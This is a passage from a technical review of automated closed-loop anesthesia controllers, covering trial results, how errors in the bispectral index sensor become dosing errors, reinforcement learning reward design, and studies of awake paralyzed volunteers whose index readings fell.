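The controllers do well by these measures. *Titration of propofol for anesthetic induction and maintenance* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) compared the propofol-only version with anesthetists who adjusted propofol by hand toward the same target. The index spent 89% of the maintenance phase between 40 and 60 under the controller and 70% under manual control. Most of the improvement came from less time in deep anesthesia. The index was below 40 for 8% of the phase under the controller, compared with 26% under manual control. Patients in the automated group had their breathing tubes removed 7 minutes after the propofol stopped, instead of 10. Induction was slower, at 320 seconds instead of 271, but used less drug. A 2011 trial of the dual-loop version also found that it controlled the index better than manual adjustment did, according to HealthDay's *Automated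 Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective*.

The largest margin among these comparisons comes from India. *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016) compared the CLADS system with manual control at six hospitals. The median absolute performance error was 10% with CLADS and 18% with manual control, and the global scores were 24 and 51. Wobble hardly differed, at 9 and 10. The anesthetists seem to have kept the index about as steady as the machine did, but at a value some way from 50.

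| System | Patients | Time on target, automatic | Time on target, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's propofol loop (2006) | 164 | 89% | 70% |
| CLADS (2016) | 242 | 81% | 55% |
| CONCERT-CL, from Yu Liu's trial (2015) | 180 | 84% | 80% |
| AsisTIVA (2023), target 35–55 | 120 | 96% | 88% |

Automation increased the time on target by 4 to 26 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from the manual groups. The automatic systems kept the index on target 81% to 96% of the time, and the anesthetists did so 55% to 88% of the time. An automatic system can improve little on an anesthetist who watches the BIS closely. Yu Liu and colleagues allowed only experienced anesthesiologists to administer the drugs, and they found no significant difference between automatic and manual control in deep anesthesia, propofol dose or time to removal of the breathing tube.

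Two meta-analyses from 2017 found that closed-loop control increased time at the target depth by around 15 points on average. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Pasin, Greco and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 trials with 1,284 patients and found a gain of 15.2 points, with recovery 1.6 minutes sooner. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) covered 15 anesthesia trials and reported a confidence interval of 11.7 to 23.1 points for the gain. Both found large differences between trials, consistent with the pattern in the table.

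The newest and largest of the BIS reviews, by Felippe and colleagues (*British Journal of Anaesthesia*, June 2026), included 17 trials with 1,898 patients, according to Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*. Closed-loop control increased the time within 10 points of the target by 17.6%, or about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation. Time below 40 fell, time above 60 did not change, and breathing tubes came out sooner. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* adds that deep anesthesia fell by 17.2% and recovery was 1.7 minutes faster.

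Almost all the extra time on target therefore replaced time spent too deep. Total propofol consumption was still the same in both groups, so the controllers seem to have spread the drug more evenly over the operation. The effect on propofol use varies from trial to trial. In Joosten and colleagues' trial, the automated group received less propofol and more remifentanil, as one might expect from a controller that tries the opioid first.

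The gains are smaller on outcomes that do not depend on the index. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* pooled 20 studies with 1,402 subjects and found that heart rate was under control 90.9% of the time with automation and 86.6% without it, and blood pressure 88.2% and 85.1%. In *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024) found that automation shortened recovery after propofol by 1.3 minutes. That difference is real but hardly justifies buying a machine. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, and still describe the technology as a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit.

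Joosten and colleagues studied an outcome that patients would care about more than the index, their cognition after surgery. They gave 90 patients aged 60 or over either manual care or three controllers at once, for anesthesia, fluids and breathing. A week after surgery, the median loss on a 30-point cognitive test was one point in the manual group and zero in the automated group. The difference was statistically significant in the planned analysis (P = 0.033) but not after adjustment for scores before surgery (P = 0.14), and a battery of more specific tests did not show a difference. Even if the effect is real, the design cannot show which controller caused it.

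### What the trials measured about awareness

The trial reports mostly cover awareness in a short safety note. Liu and colleagues interviewed their patients in the recovery unit and again on the second or third day, and none of the 601 analyzed remembered the operation. Joosten and colleagues report no awareness, and Nagata and colleagues report that nobody woke during surgery.

These numbers are too small to show much about how often patients remember their surgery. If one or two patients per thousand do so under ordinary care, we would expect about one case among 601 patients, with a fair chance of none. Even with no cases in 601, the true rate could be as high as five per thousand. Among the 1,898 patients in Felippe's review, we would expect only one or two cases in each arm at the ordinary rate. A trial would need roughly 23,500 patients per arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting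 a doubling from one per thousand to two. Interviews also miss episodes of awareness that patients have forgotten.

Medical Dialogues reports that automation reduced deep anesthesia without raising the risk of awareness. Its evidence on awareness is that patients did not spend more time with a BIS above 60, which is a monitor reading rather than a direct measure of awareness.

The only case of recall in these studies had a mechanical cause. Castellanos Peñaranda and colleagues followed 93 patients in Colombia under a controller that used a different index, from the SEDLine monitor. One patient remembered hearing sounds during surgery, after the line that carried both drugs into the vein had come loose. A controller can increase the propofol infusion rate when this happens, but the drug does not reach the patient.

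### The case for automation

Joosten and colleagues, who support closed-loop anesthesia, argue that keeping a physiological variable in a narrow range takes constant attention and frequent small adjustments, which an anesthetist with other duties often cannot provide. A computer does not get distracted or tired. In Yu Liu's trial, the controller changed the propofol target about 32 times an hour, while the anesthetists changed it about 7 times. The group believes that nobody could keep adjusting it as often as the controller by hand, and that automating the work frees the anesthetist to watch the surgery and the patient's other organs.

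Another argument for automation is consistency. In the CLADS trial, performance differed significantly among the six hospitals under manual control but not under automation. With automation, two patients having the same operation in different hospitals would presumably get more similar anesthetics. Nagata and colleagues also hope to remove disparities in the quality of anesthesia.

Supporters also argue that manual practice is biased toward deep anesthesia. Awareness during surgery is a serious harm that patients remember and sue over, while the harm from too much anesthetic is diffuse and hard to trace to the dose. Anesthetists therefore have good reason to err on the deep side, and the time patients in the manual groups spent with an index below 40 suggests that they do. A controller isn't subject to this incentive, so it can reduce overdosing without leaving more patients too lightly anesthetized,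 as measured by the index it controls.

None of the developers proposes to remove the anesthetist. Yu Liu and colleagues write that one must always be present, and Nagata and colleagues write that only trained specialists should use their system, AsisTIVA, with continuous supervision. Although the results favored AsisTIVA, Nagata and colleagues tested whether it was "non-inferior" to anesthesiologists, to avoid alarming colleagues about their jobs. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists published guidelines for such systems in 2023, before AsisTIVA went on sale. In France, Ngai Liu co-founded MedSteer, whose EasyTIVA system also adjusts propofol and remifentanil to a BIS target. *Assessing a Foreign Closed Loop Control Anesthesia System for US Military Care* (2023) describes tests of EasyTIVA for possible use on military casualties.

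The argument about attention and consistency seems right, because a machine is better than a busy person at keeping the index near 50. But how much the patient benefits depends on how well the index reflects that patient's depth of anesthesia.

### How sensor error becomes dosing error

The invented patient from the start of this section can show what happens if the number is wrong. Add an offset b to the index:

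index = 95 − 10c + b

The concentration c acts on the patient's consciousness, while the offset b changes only the display. The offset might come from muscle activity in the forehead, which raised the index by about 14 points in the worked example for the reconstructed BIS formula. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real patient or monitor.

A controller with integral action keeps adjusting the dose until the index is 50. Setting the equation equal to 50 and solving for c gives

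c = (45 + b) / 10

| Offset b | Concentration under the controller | Display under the controller | Index without the offset | Display at a fixed 4.5 µg/ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 µg/ml | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| +15 | 6.0 µg/ml | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| −15 | 3.0 µg/ml | 50 | 65 | 35 |

The controller displays 50 in every row. With an offset of +15 it gives a third more drug than the patient needs, and with an offset of −15 it gives a third less. Without the offset, the underdosed patient's index would be 65, close to the value at which only half of the calibration volunteers were unconscious. The anesthetist sees an ideal reading, and once the index has settled, the trial measures are also perfect, with 100% of the time on target, zero absolute error and zero wobble.

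At a fixed dose, the same offsets would have moved the display to 65 or 35. Those readings would also be wrong, but unusual enough to make someone check the patient. The controller changes the dose to keep the display at the target, so the reading looks normal and the dose is unusual instead.

A controller that holds the index less closely to its target leaves some of the sensor error visible on the display. If the proportional-only rule starts at 4.5 µg/ml and adds 0.1 µg/ml for each point the display reads above 50, a sensor offset of +15 makes it settle at 5.25 µg/ml with the display at 57.5. Half of the offset remains on the display, and extra drug cancels the other half. A higher gain shifts more of the error into the dose, and integral action shifts all of it. The controller with integral action scores best on the usual measures, although it hides the error completely. An anesthetist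 who adjusts the pump by hand to keep the display at 50 makes the same mistake, but less exactly.

An offset in the index causes a larger dosing error where the index responds less steeply to the drug. In this example, the index falls 10 points per µg/ml, so a 15-point offset shifts the concentration by 1.5 µg/ml. On the flatter part of the real dose-response curve, the index might fall only 5 points per µg/ml, and the same offset would shift the concentration by 3 µg/ml.

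The anesthetist can still check the dose on the pump's screen. A concentration of 3.0 µg/ml is a clue if one expected 4.5, but a weak one, because doses vary so much between patients. Among the patients in Liu's trial who breathed no nitrous oxide, the middle half used between 4.0 and 5.9 milligrams of propofol per kilogram per hour.

A concentration limit can make the error visible again. Suppose the controller may not go above 5 µg/ml, the maximum in Liu's design. With an offset of +15 it would need 6.0 µg/ml to reach 50, so it stops at 5.0 and the display stays at 95 − 50 + 15 = 60. Such a high index at the maximum concentration needs an explanation. The limit also protects the patient by keeping the offset-free index at 45 instead of 35.

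The same limits do not correct the offset of −15, because 3.0 µg/ml is well inside the permitted range. Liu's minimum of 1.3 µg/ml would not take effect until the offset passed −32. At that concentration, the index without the offset would be 82, a value at which most of the calibration volunteers were still conscious. In this example, the limits catch a modest error toward overdose but miss a large error toward waking. A higher minimum would catch more of these errors, but it would overdose patients who need little drug.

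Even a visible error is ambiguous. A patient with an accurate monitor and a high need for propofol might have an index of 110 − 10c, where c is the propofol concentration in µg/ml. A patient whose true index is 95 − 10c would show the same numbers at every dose if the monitor read 15 points too high. At 5 µg/ml, the resistant patient still needs more propofol, while the one with the faulty reading already has too much. In Joosten and colleagues' trial, anesthetists overrode the propofol maximum of 3 µg/ml in 9 of the 45 patients under automated control, and the remifentanil maximum in 13, to keep the index between 40 and 60. If any of those high readings was false, the override brought the index back to normal by giving the patient more drug than they needed.

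## Reinforcement learning controllers rewarded by the index

A PID controller follows a formula that an engineer wrote and tuned. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent develops its own rule by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action and gets a number (the reward). Over many repetitions it learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. In anesthesia the action is a dose, and the designer has to decide what to reward.

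### Learning on simulated patients

Trial and error on real patients would injure some of them, so the early designers used simulated ones. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, described an agent that receives two things every five seconds: the distance of the smoothed BIS from its target, and the recent change in that distance. It then picks one of 15 propofol infusion rates, from zero to 60 milligrams a minute. The reward is

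r = −|BIS − target|

so a reading 8 points off costs 8, whether it is too high or too low.

The simulated patient was a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. A compartment model calculated the drug concentration in the brain from each infusion, and a small neural network estimated the BIS from that concentration, following the median response of 18 young, healthy volunteers. Training took 50 million simulated episodes, about a week on a desktop computer, and produced a fixed table of the infusion rate to use in each state. The agent could have kept learning during use, but Moore's group thought an ethics board would more readily approve a rule that does not change. They chose reinforcement learning because a PID controller tuned for one patient at one depth may perform poorly with a different patient or at a different depth.

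The agent then anesthetized 15 healthy volunteers, holding each at a BIS of 40 for about half an hour and at 60 for about as long. Instead of surgery, the volunteers received an electrical stimulus to the thigh. According to the paper's summary, the index stayed within 5 points of the target for a median of 85.5% of the time, but the median of the paper's figures for individual volunteers is 76%. Control was better at 60 than at 40, where the BIS responds less to extra drug.

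Induction took about 12.5 minutes because the reward penalized overshoot, so the agent approached the target gradually. An anesthetist gives a large first dose and deals with any overshoot afterwards. Moore and colleagues remark that few surgeons would appreciate the slow induction, and suggest using a separate agent for that phase.

Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a small neural network, because a table grows exponentially with each added input and can give jumpy doses. Their simulator computes a "level of unconsciousness" y, which runs from 0 (conscious) to 1 (brain death):

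y = x^γ / (C^γ + x^γ)

Here x is the propofol concentration in the brain, C is the concentration at which y reaches one half, and γ sets how steep the curve is. The agent receives the gap between the measured level and the target, the change in the measured level over the last 30 seconds, the target, and a forecast of how much the brain concentration will change in the next 30 seconds if the pump stops. Every five seconds it gives either 8.35 mg of propofol or none. In testing, the best version turned the network's probability of infusing into a continuous infusion rate.

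The reward for each run is minus the sum of |target − y|, where y is the true value before the simulator adds measurement noise. The training program ran 16 simulations at a time, kept the best 30% and adjusted the network toward the choices made in them. The simulated patients varied in age, size and sensitivity to the drug. Schamberg and colleagues liked simulation because they could choose the range of patients and because the agent could observe the effects of its own doses, which it cannot do with old records.

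In 1,000 simulated test cases, the reinforcement learning controller had a median absolute error of 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for a PID controller. The PID controller was at some disadvantage because the designers tuned it by a rule of thumb on one generic patient. They concede that better tuning might help it. According to MIT News, a later version of the reinforcement learning controller also closely matched the doses that anesthesiologists had recorded.

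### Learning from recorded operations

A simulator built from population averages may fit an individual badly, so Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, trained an agent on the records of 1,293 operations at a Chinese hospital rather than in a simulator. The state has 19 variables, including age, weight, recent blood pressures and the dose of the opioid sufentanil. The action is a propofol rate between zero and the highest rate in the records.

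Unlike the other three agents, this one has a reward based on blood pressure and a state that contains no EEG. It earns +1 when mean arterial pressure is within 15% of a target, +0.5 when it is 15% to 30% away, and −1 beyond that. The steps keep the agent from reacting to every small fluctuation caused by a loose sensor. Cai and colleagues chose blood pressure because it is easy to obtain and reflects the patient's general condition. But a paralyzed patient could be awake with a steady pressure near the target, and the agent would still receive full reward.

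The details of the reward are odd too. The target is the patient's average pressure over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation is over. There is also a penalty for drug use:

−(|pressure − target| / target) × dose

Cai and colleagues wanted this to encourage low doses when the pressure is near its target, without discouraging higher doses when it is far away. As printed, the formula does the opposite, because it is zero at the target and grows as the pressure moves away from it.

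An agent trained on old records can also assign a high value to a dose that no anesthetist ever gave, and the records contain nothing to correct that estimate. Cai and colleagues countered this by lowering the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records and penalizing the agent for straying from what an anesthetist would plausibly have done. The agent's recommendations differed from the recorded doses by 7.9% on average, compared with 79% for a standard algorithm trained on the same records without these constraints.

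The constrained agent's mean dose was 3.72 mg/kg per hour and the anesthetists' was 3.92, a small gap given that two experienced anesthetists can differ by 1 mg/kg per hour on the same case. A second model, also trained on the records, estimated that the agent would collect 73 points of reward per operation and the anesthetists 59. No patient received the agent's doses, so the 73 is a prediction about how blood pressure would have responded to them.

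Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, returned to the BIS and used two agents, one for propofol and one for remifentanil. Both receive 15 variables, among them the BIS, heart rate, blood pressure and estimated drug concentrations, and each sets the volume of its drug every 30 seconds. They share the reward

r = exp(−(BIS − 50)² / (2 × 20²))

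which is 1 at a BIS of 50, 0.88 at 40 or 60, and 0.61 at 30 or 70. Like Moore's reward, it treats too deep and too light as equally bad, although more than half of the volunteers in the BIS calibration study still responded to speech at 70.

Li and colleagues point out that the BIS does not capture immobility or the body's automatic responses to surgery. They still rewarded only the BIS, because it ranked as the most important patient variable in three prediction models they fitted to their data. That ranking measures how useful the BIS is for prediction, not how well it tracks consciousness.

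Their simulator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the patient's next readings from the current ones and the drugs given. They built it from 550 general and 459 chest operations in VitalDB, a public database. In general surgery, the agents with the highest total reward reduced the typical deviation from a BIS of 50 to about 9%, compared with 21% under the recorded anesthetists. In chest surgery, the best result was 19%, compared with 22% under the anesthetists, and the worst agents did about as well as the anesthetists. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because it compares simulated readings with real ones, and the anesthetists presumably were not trying to hold the index at exactly 50.

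### What the simulated patients leave out

In Schamberg's simulator, the true level of unconsciousness depends only on the drug concentration and the patient's fixed sensitivity to it. The measured level differs from the true level by random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017. A nearly awake patient, with a true level of 0.1, would give a reading of 0.5 only if the noise were 23 standard deviations from zero. Moore's simulated patient has a BIS but no separate variable for consciousness. Neither program can produce a patient who is awake while the monitor reads 50, so an agent never encounters one in training, and good scores on a thousand simulated cases don't show how it would treat one.

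Moore and colleagues tested their agent on patients with shifted readings. They added a constant to each patient's BIS, along with noise and temporary increases for surgical stimulation, and interpreted a positive constant as tolerance to propofol or the effect of a more painful operation. That constant is arithmetically the same as the sensor offset that muscle activity might cause, so the simulator would score extra drug as a success even if the high reading were false.

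Tests on volunteers exposed a different gap in the agent's training, which had never included a low BIS without the drug to explain it. When the target rose from 40 to 60 for eight volunteers, the agent stopped the pump and waited for the BIS to rise, which was correct by its reward. In five of them, natural sleep seems to have taken over. One had received no propofol for ten minutes and still had a BIS near 40, while the drug model predicted almost 87. A voice command and a shake of the shoulder woke this volunteer at once. Moore and colleagues note that surgery and a noisy operating room would normally prevent natural sleep, so this particular failure is unlikely in practice.

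Learning the simulator from real operations does not solve the problem. Li's records may well include patients who were conscious for a time, since about a third responded in the pooled forearm studies. But nobody recorded who was conscious, so the random forest could not learn to predict it. Averaging many trees also tends to smooth away rare events, as Li and colleagues say when explaining why their simulator predicts body temperature poorly.

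If a designer added consciousness to the simulator, the reward would also have to change, because −|BIS − target| is the same whether or not the patient is awake. For example, a new reward might deduct one point for each BIS point away from 50 and 1,000 points if the patient is conscious. If the chance of consciousness follows a logistic curve through the calibration figures, 50% at a BIS of 67 and 5% at 50, the expected reward is highest at a BIS of about 37. An agent that receives only the BIS cannot identify the one patient in twenty who is awake at 50, so it gives all twenty more drug. To do better, it needs a state that includes other information about whether the patient is conscious.

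Li's agents already have information that might reveal a misleading BIS reading, such as a drug concentration too low to explain it. But using this information raises their reward only if it helps them predict where the BIS will go next. Moore and colleagues call anesthesia a textbook case of control under partial observability, in which the agent has to infer the state from imperfect evidence, and recommend methods designed for it.

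A PID controller tuned on the same simulated patients would have the same blind spot. The simulators do train controllers to handle the drug's delay and the differences between patients, as they were built to do, and Moore's table worked on people who were not part of its training.

### Recorded doses compared with reward alone

Anesthetists respond to things that the database doesn't record. One who sees a patient move, or distrusts a low reading, may maintain the propofol dose, but the record shows only the dose and not the reason. An agent that has to stay close to recorded doses can inherit some of this caution, along with the bias toward deep anesthesia. Because it can only copy what anesthetists usually do in a given state, it will tend to give the usual dose when the reason for an unusual one is missing from the state.

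Training on clinical records is not enough to preserve that judgment. Li and colleagues trained some of their agents entirely on recorded operations, but rewarded them based on the BIS and did not require them to stay near the recorded doses. The anesthetists had typically given a large first dose and then kept the rate almost constant, but the agents adjusted both drugs rapidly from step to step, much like the agents trained in the simulator. Cai's constraint preserves more of the anesthetists' habits, but the agent's agreement with them is then little evidence of whether it is right when they are wrong.

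*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System* (2026) has the same limit, though it tests a different kind of program, one that combines hand-written rules with a neural network. The study compared the program's recommendations with anesthesiologists' decisions for 1,008 patients at six Chinese centers. The two agreed 91% of the time on adjusting propofol but only 69% on whether to raise or lower it. The researchers treated the anesthesiologists' decisions as the standard and deliberately had no expert review the program's, so the study can't show which was right when they disagreed.

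One could also reward outcomes instead of a monitor reading. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) does this with data from 47,144 intensive care stays. Its agents recommend hourly doses of propofol, opioids and other sedatives to reduce pain and deaths, and they use a network with memory to make up for what a single set of measurements leaves out. Hospitals can observe deaths, but consciousness during surgery would be harder to use in a reward because somebody would first have to detect it.

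### Trials in patients

Much of the recent work is still in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* reports that a simulated 2025 propofol agent by Zhang and Wang kept BIS between 40 and 60 for more of the time than PID control did. But reinforcement learning has begun to move into clinics. FindATrial's *AI-controlled anesthesia during gastrointestinal endoscopy* lists five Chinese hospitals recruiting for a trial with 164 planned participants. One sponsor is Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, whose staff co-wrote the paper on the two-drug agents. Veeva, which also lists the trial, describes it as a randomized, double-blind comparison with experienced anesthesiologists.

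In a smaller trial in Beijing, the anesthesiologist sees the program's recommended doses of propofol and remifentanil on a screen and decides what to give. The trial focuses on low blood pressure during surgery. BiotechHunter's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia* lists it as not yet recruiting, with 40 participants planned and a planned finish in December 2025.

The endoscopy trial enrolls only fairly healthy adults under 66 having procedures that last less than an hour. Endoscopy seldom requires a paralyzing drug, so a patient who gets too little propofol can usually move or speak, unlike many patients in longer operations.

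## Awake volunteers given paralyzing drugs

If the bispectral index tracks consciousness, it should stay near its usual waking value of about 95 in a healthy person who receives a neuromuscular blocking drug but no anesthetic. A few groups have tested this, often on themselves or their colleagues.

### Three volunteers without an anesthetic

Messner, Beese and colleagues (2003), in *The bispectral index declines during neuromuscular block in fully awake persons*, gave three volunteers the paralyzing drugs alcuronium and suxamethonium (called succinylcholine in the United States) and nothing else. The volunteers were the researchers themselves, according to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*. The group recorded the BIS and, separately, the electrical activity of the facial muscles.

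All three volunteers were fully conscious the whole time, but the index fell from 96 or 97 as their muscle activity disappeared. In the one volunteer who became completely paralyzed, it fell to 33, and when the group repeated the experiment on the same person, it fell to 9. The other two were only partly paralyzed, and their lowest values were 64 and 57. The index recovered when the facial muscles became active again.

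A BIS of 9 is odd even for a false reading. In the later BIS software that Connor analyzed, values that low come from the burst suppression rule, and a 9 would mean that the EEG had been flat for 82% of the last minute, which does not happen in an awake brain. Perhaps the older software used a different rule, or the monitor classified a low-voltage waking EEG as flat once the muscle signal was gone. Messner's group did not record the raw EEG, so nobody can check.

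### Ten volunteers, two drugs and two monitors

Peter Schuller, an anesthetist at Cairns Hospital in Australia, led a larger version of the experiment in 2013 and published it with his colleagues in 2015. The ten volunteers all worked in anesthesia. Under the plan in the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *B-AWAKE* (2013), each volunteer received suxamethonium at 1.5 mg per kilogram of body weight and, at least two weeks later, rocuronium at 0.7 mg/kg, followed by its antidote sugammadex. Before giving each paralyzing drug, the researchers recorded five minutes of BIS readings to confirm that the values were in the awake range.

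Schuller's team used two versions of the BIS monitor, both in clinical use at the time, and a conventional 22-channel EEG. They also used the isolated forearm technique, and the volunteers showed directly that they were conscious by signaling with a hand while the BIS index fell.

Soon after the drug took effect, the index dropped to around 80, and several minutes later it dropped sharply again. The lowest values were 44 and 47, well inside the range the manufacturer recommends for surgery, and some volunteers spent several minutes below 60. The two drugs had similar effects, and neither monitor was consistently better. The index did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again.

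These minimum values were not typical. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, the second half of the blog post, reports that the index fell to a median of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium. Most anesthetists would consider those readings too high for surgery. But half of the volunteers in the BIS calibration study had lost consciousness at about 66, while everyone in Schuller's experiment was awake.

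Paralysis does not seem to have made the volunteers drowsy, although it might have done so by reducing signals from stretch receptors in the muscles, which may help keep the brain aroused. The 22-channel recording did not change except for the loss of muscle activity and eye movements, and the volunteers did not describe drowsiness. Many were anxious, and one said afterwards, "I honestly felt that I was going to die."

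### Why the index falls

The BIS rises when the forehead signal has more high-frequency power relative to slower activity. Schuller explains that in an awake person, more than 90% of the power above 30 Hz comes from muscle. Anesthesia relaxes the forehead muscles even without a paralyzing drug, so this power usually disappears as the patient loses consciousness. Muscle activity is therefore a useful but indirect sign of wakefulness in an unparalyzed patient. A paralyzing drug removes this activity without making the patient unconscious.

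Suppose that paralysis removes 90% of the power between 30 and 47 Hz and leaves the power between 11 and 20 Hz unchanged. The ratio of the two falls tenfold, so the beta ratio, which is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, falls by 1.

Lee's reconstruction of the BIS formula gives a rough idea of what this does to the index. The following inputs are invented, but plausible for someone awake with no burst suppression:

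| | Before paralysis | After paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Beta ratio | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| Spectral edge | 30 Hz | 19.5 Hz |
| EMG | 47 dB | 28 dB |
| Reconstructed index | 86 | 56 |

The index drops by 30 points although nothing in the brain has changed. Lee and colleagues fitted their equations to surgical patients, so the exact values mean little for awake people, but 56 is within the range Schuller's team observed.

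The formula may also explain why the fall came in two stages. According to Schuller, the BIS program sometimes uses features of the previous four minutes to decide which of its frequency ratios to apply. The first drop could come from the immediate loss of muscle power, and the second from the program switching to another ratio. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the volunteers' recordings through Connor's copy of the program.

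An objection in the blog post is that Connor found no deliberate use of muscle activity in the BIS algorithm. This is a weak defense of the monitor, because the algorithm doesn't need a separate term for muscle activity to respond to it if most of the power in one of its frequency bands comes from muscle.

### The same recordings on other monitors

Schuller's team had kept the EEG recordings, so they could test other monitors without paralyzing anyone again. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) replayed them into an Entropy monitor through a calibrated electronic system, in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*. State entropy fell below 60 in eight of nine rocuronium recordings and nine of ten suxamethonium recordings. The developers of state entropy had limited it to frequencies below 32 Hz to keep muscle activity from affecting it, but muscle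 activity extends well below that frequency.

They played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not always give the same values. They traced most of the variation to a cycle inside the Entropy system, so the result depended partly on where in the cycle a recording started.

*Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) did the same with the Conox monitor. Its index of consciousness, qCON, fell below 60 in 15 of 19 recordings, and 42% of all its values during paralysis were below 60. These replays show that the problem is not limited to the BIS formula, but they add no new volunteers, so they can't show whether other people would react the same way.

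Lichtenfeld, Kratzer and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite test in *The Influence of Electromyographic on Electroencephalogram-Based Monitoring*, adding muscle signals from the forearms of 18 healthy volunteers to EEG recordings from anesthetized, paralyzed surgical patients. Signals recorded while the volunteers squeezed a grip strengthener raised the BIS, Conox and Entropy values. Even signals from a relaxed arm raised the BIS and qCON, though not the Entropy values.

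Suxamethonium can raise or lower the BIS, because it makes muscles twitch before it paralyzes them. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* (Choi, Na and colleagues, 2017) reports on 63 patients who were already anesthetized. Their average BIS rose from 48.5 before the injection to 69.3 just after the twitching. An anesthetist who relied on that reading alone would have concluded that the patients were waking up.

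### Testing muscle and consciousness separately

Researchers have proposed hundreds of other EEG measures of consciousness, some of them with more theory behind them than the commercial indices. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, published in the journal *Scientific Reports*, tested ten of these measures on recordings made at Flinders University in Australia between 2006 and 2008. Each volunteer had contributed two minutes of EEG, with eyes closed, in each of three conditions:

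1. awake, with working muscles
2. awake and paralyzed with cisatracurium, using the isolated forearm to communicate
3. still paralyzed, and deeply sedated with propofol

For each measure, Halder and colleagues trained a classifier to label five-second segments of EEG as "aware" or "unaware". They trained it on five volunteers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each volunteer had been the test case. The training data included only the ordinary awake recordings and the sedated ones, the comparison researchers normally use to validate such measures. The test data also included the recordings of awake, paralyzed volunteers.

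The table gives the percentage of segments that the classifier labeled correctly, counting "unaware" as correct for the sedated volunteers.

| Measure | Awake | Awake and paralyzed | Sedated and paralyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 100% | 1% | 96% |
| Beta power (13–26 Hz) | 99% | 33% | 96% |
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 98% | 93% | 93% |
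| Theta power (3.5–8 Hz) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Delta power (1–3.5 Hz) | 89% | 71% | 85% |

*Lempel-Ziv complexity* measures how many different patterns a signal contains, so it is higher for irregular signals. It looks almost perfect in the usual comparison, but it classified none of the segments from the awake, paralyzed volunteers as awake, because paralysis itself lowered complexity. Average complexity was 0.84 in the awake volunteers before paralysis, 0.62 after paralysis and 0.55 after propofol was added. Paralysis accounts for 0.22 of the total fall of 0.29, or about three quarters. The remaining difference of 0.07, between paralyzed volunteers who were awake and those who were sedated, was not statistically significant.

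If researchers compared only the first and last conditions, they would attribute the whole 0.29 to loss of consciousness. Adding volunteers would not correct this error, because muscle activity and consciousness would still change together in all of them. To separate the two effects, researchers need one comparison in which only muscle activity changes and another in which only consciousness changes. A good measure of consciousness should stay the same in the first comparison and differ clearly in the second.

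The same weakness affects the calibration of the commercial monitors. Schuller writes that no manufacturer claims to have calibrated its index in paralyzed patients.

Alpha power performed best of the ten measures, probably because alpha waves mostly lie below the frequencies where muscle activity is strong. But propofol itself increases alpha power, so the classifier may have learned to detect the drug rather than the loss of consciousness. Halder and colleagues warn against generalizing the result to other anesthetics. About 4% of patients anesthetized with the inhaled drugs sevoflurane or desflurane have no visible alpha waves, and a classifier based on alpha power might label them aware.

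In a further search through 55 measures, average power between 1 and 20 Hz did slightly better than alpha power. With so many candidates and only six volunteers, some measure was likely to do well by luck.

The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0% to 39% for Lempel-Ziv complexity and 44% to 97% for alpha power. Each condition had 282 segments, but segments from the same person resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to six observations than to 282. A standard formula gives the same 0% to 39% interval for zero successes in six people. Lempel-Ziv complexity clearly did badly even at the top of its interval, while alpha power might recognize fewer than half of such segments in a larger group.

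The six volunteers were also a selected group, because four of the ten people who started could not tolerate having a breathing device in the throat while awake. The five men and one woman who finished were aged 40 to 73.

Some of the volunteers may have been conscious for part of the sedated condition, in which case the "unaware" label was wrong. The propofol dose was lower than for surgery, and the volunteers could not respond because the researchers had to release the cuff before giving the drug. None of the six remembered anything from that period, but propofol impairs memory. The right-hand column of the table is therefore less certain than the middle column, which covers a period when the volunteers were awake and could communicate.

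### How much this applies to surgery

The studies had only three, ten and six volunteers. That is enough to show that a conscious person can have a BIS in the 40s, since one clear case would be sufficient, but not to estimate how often this happens, especially among older or sicker patients.

The BIS software Messner tested was already old when Schuller's team began, but the newer monitors they tested had the same problem, and so did the Conox. The manufacturer could have fixed the BIS since then. Confirming that would require a new test in awake, paralyzed people or a replay of the existing recordings through the current version.

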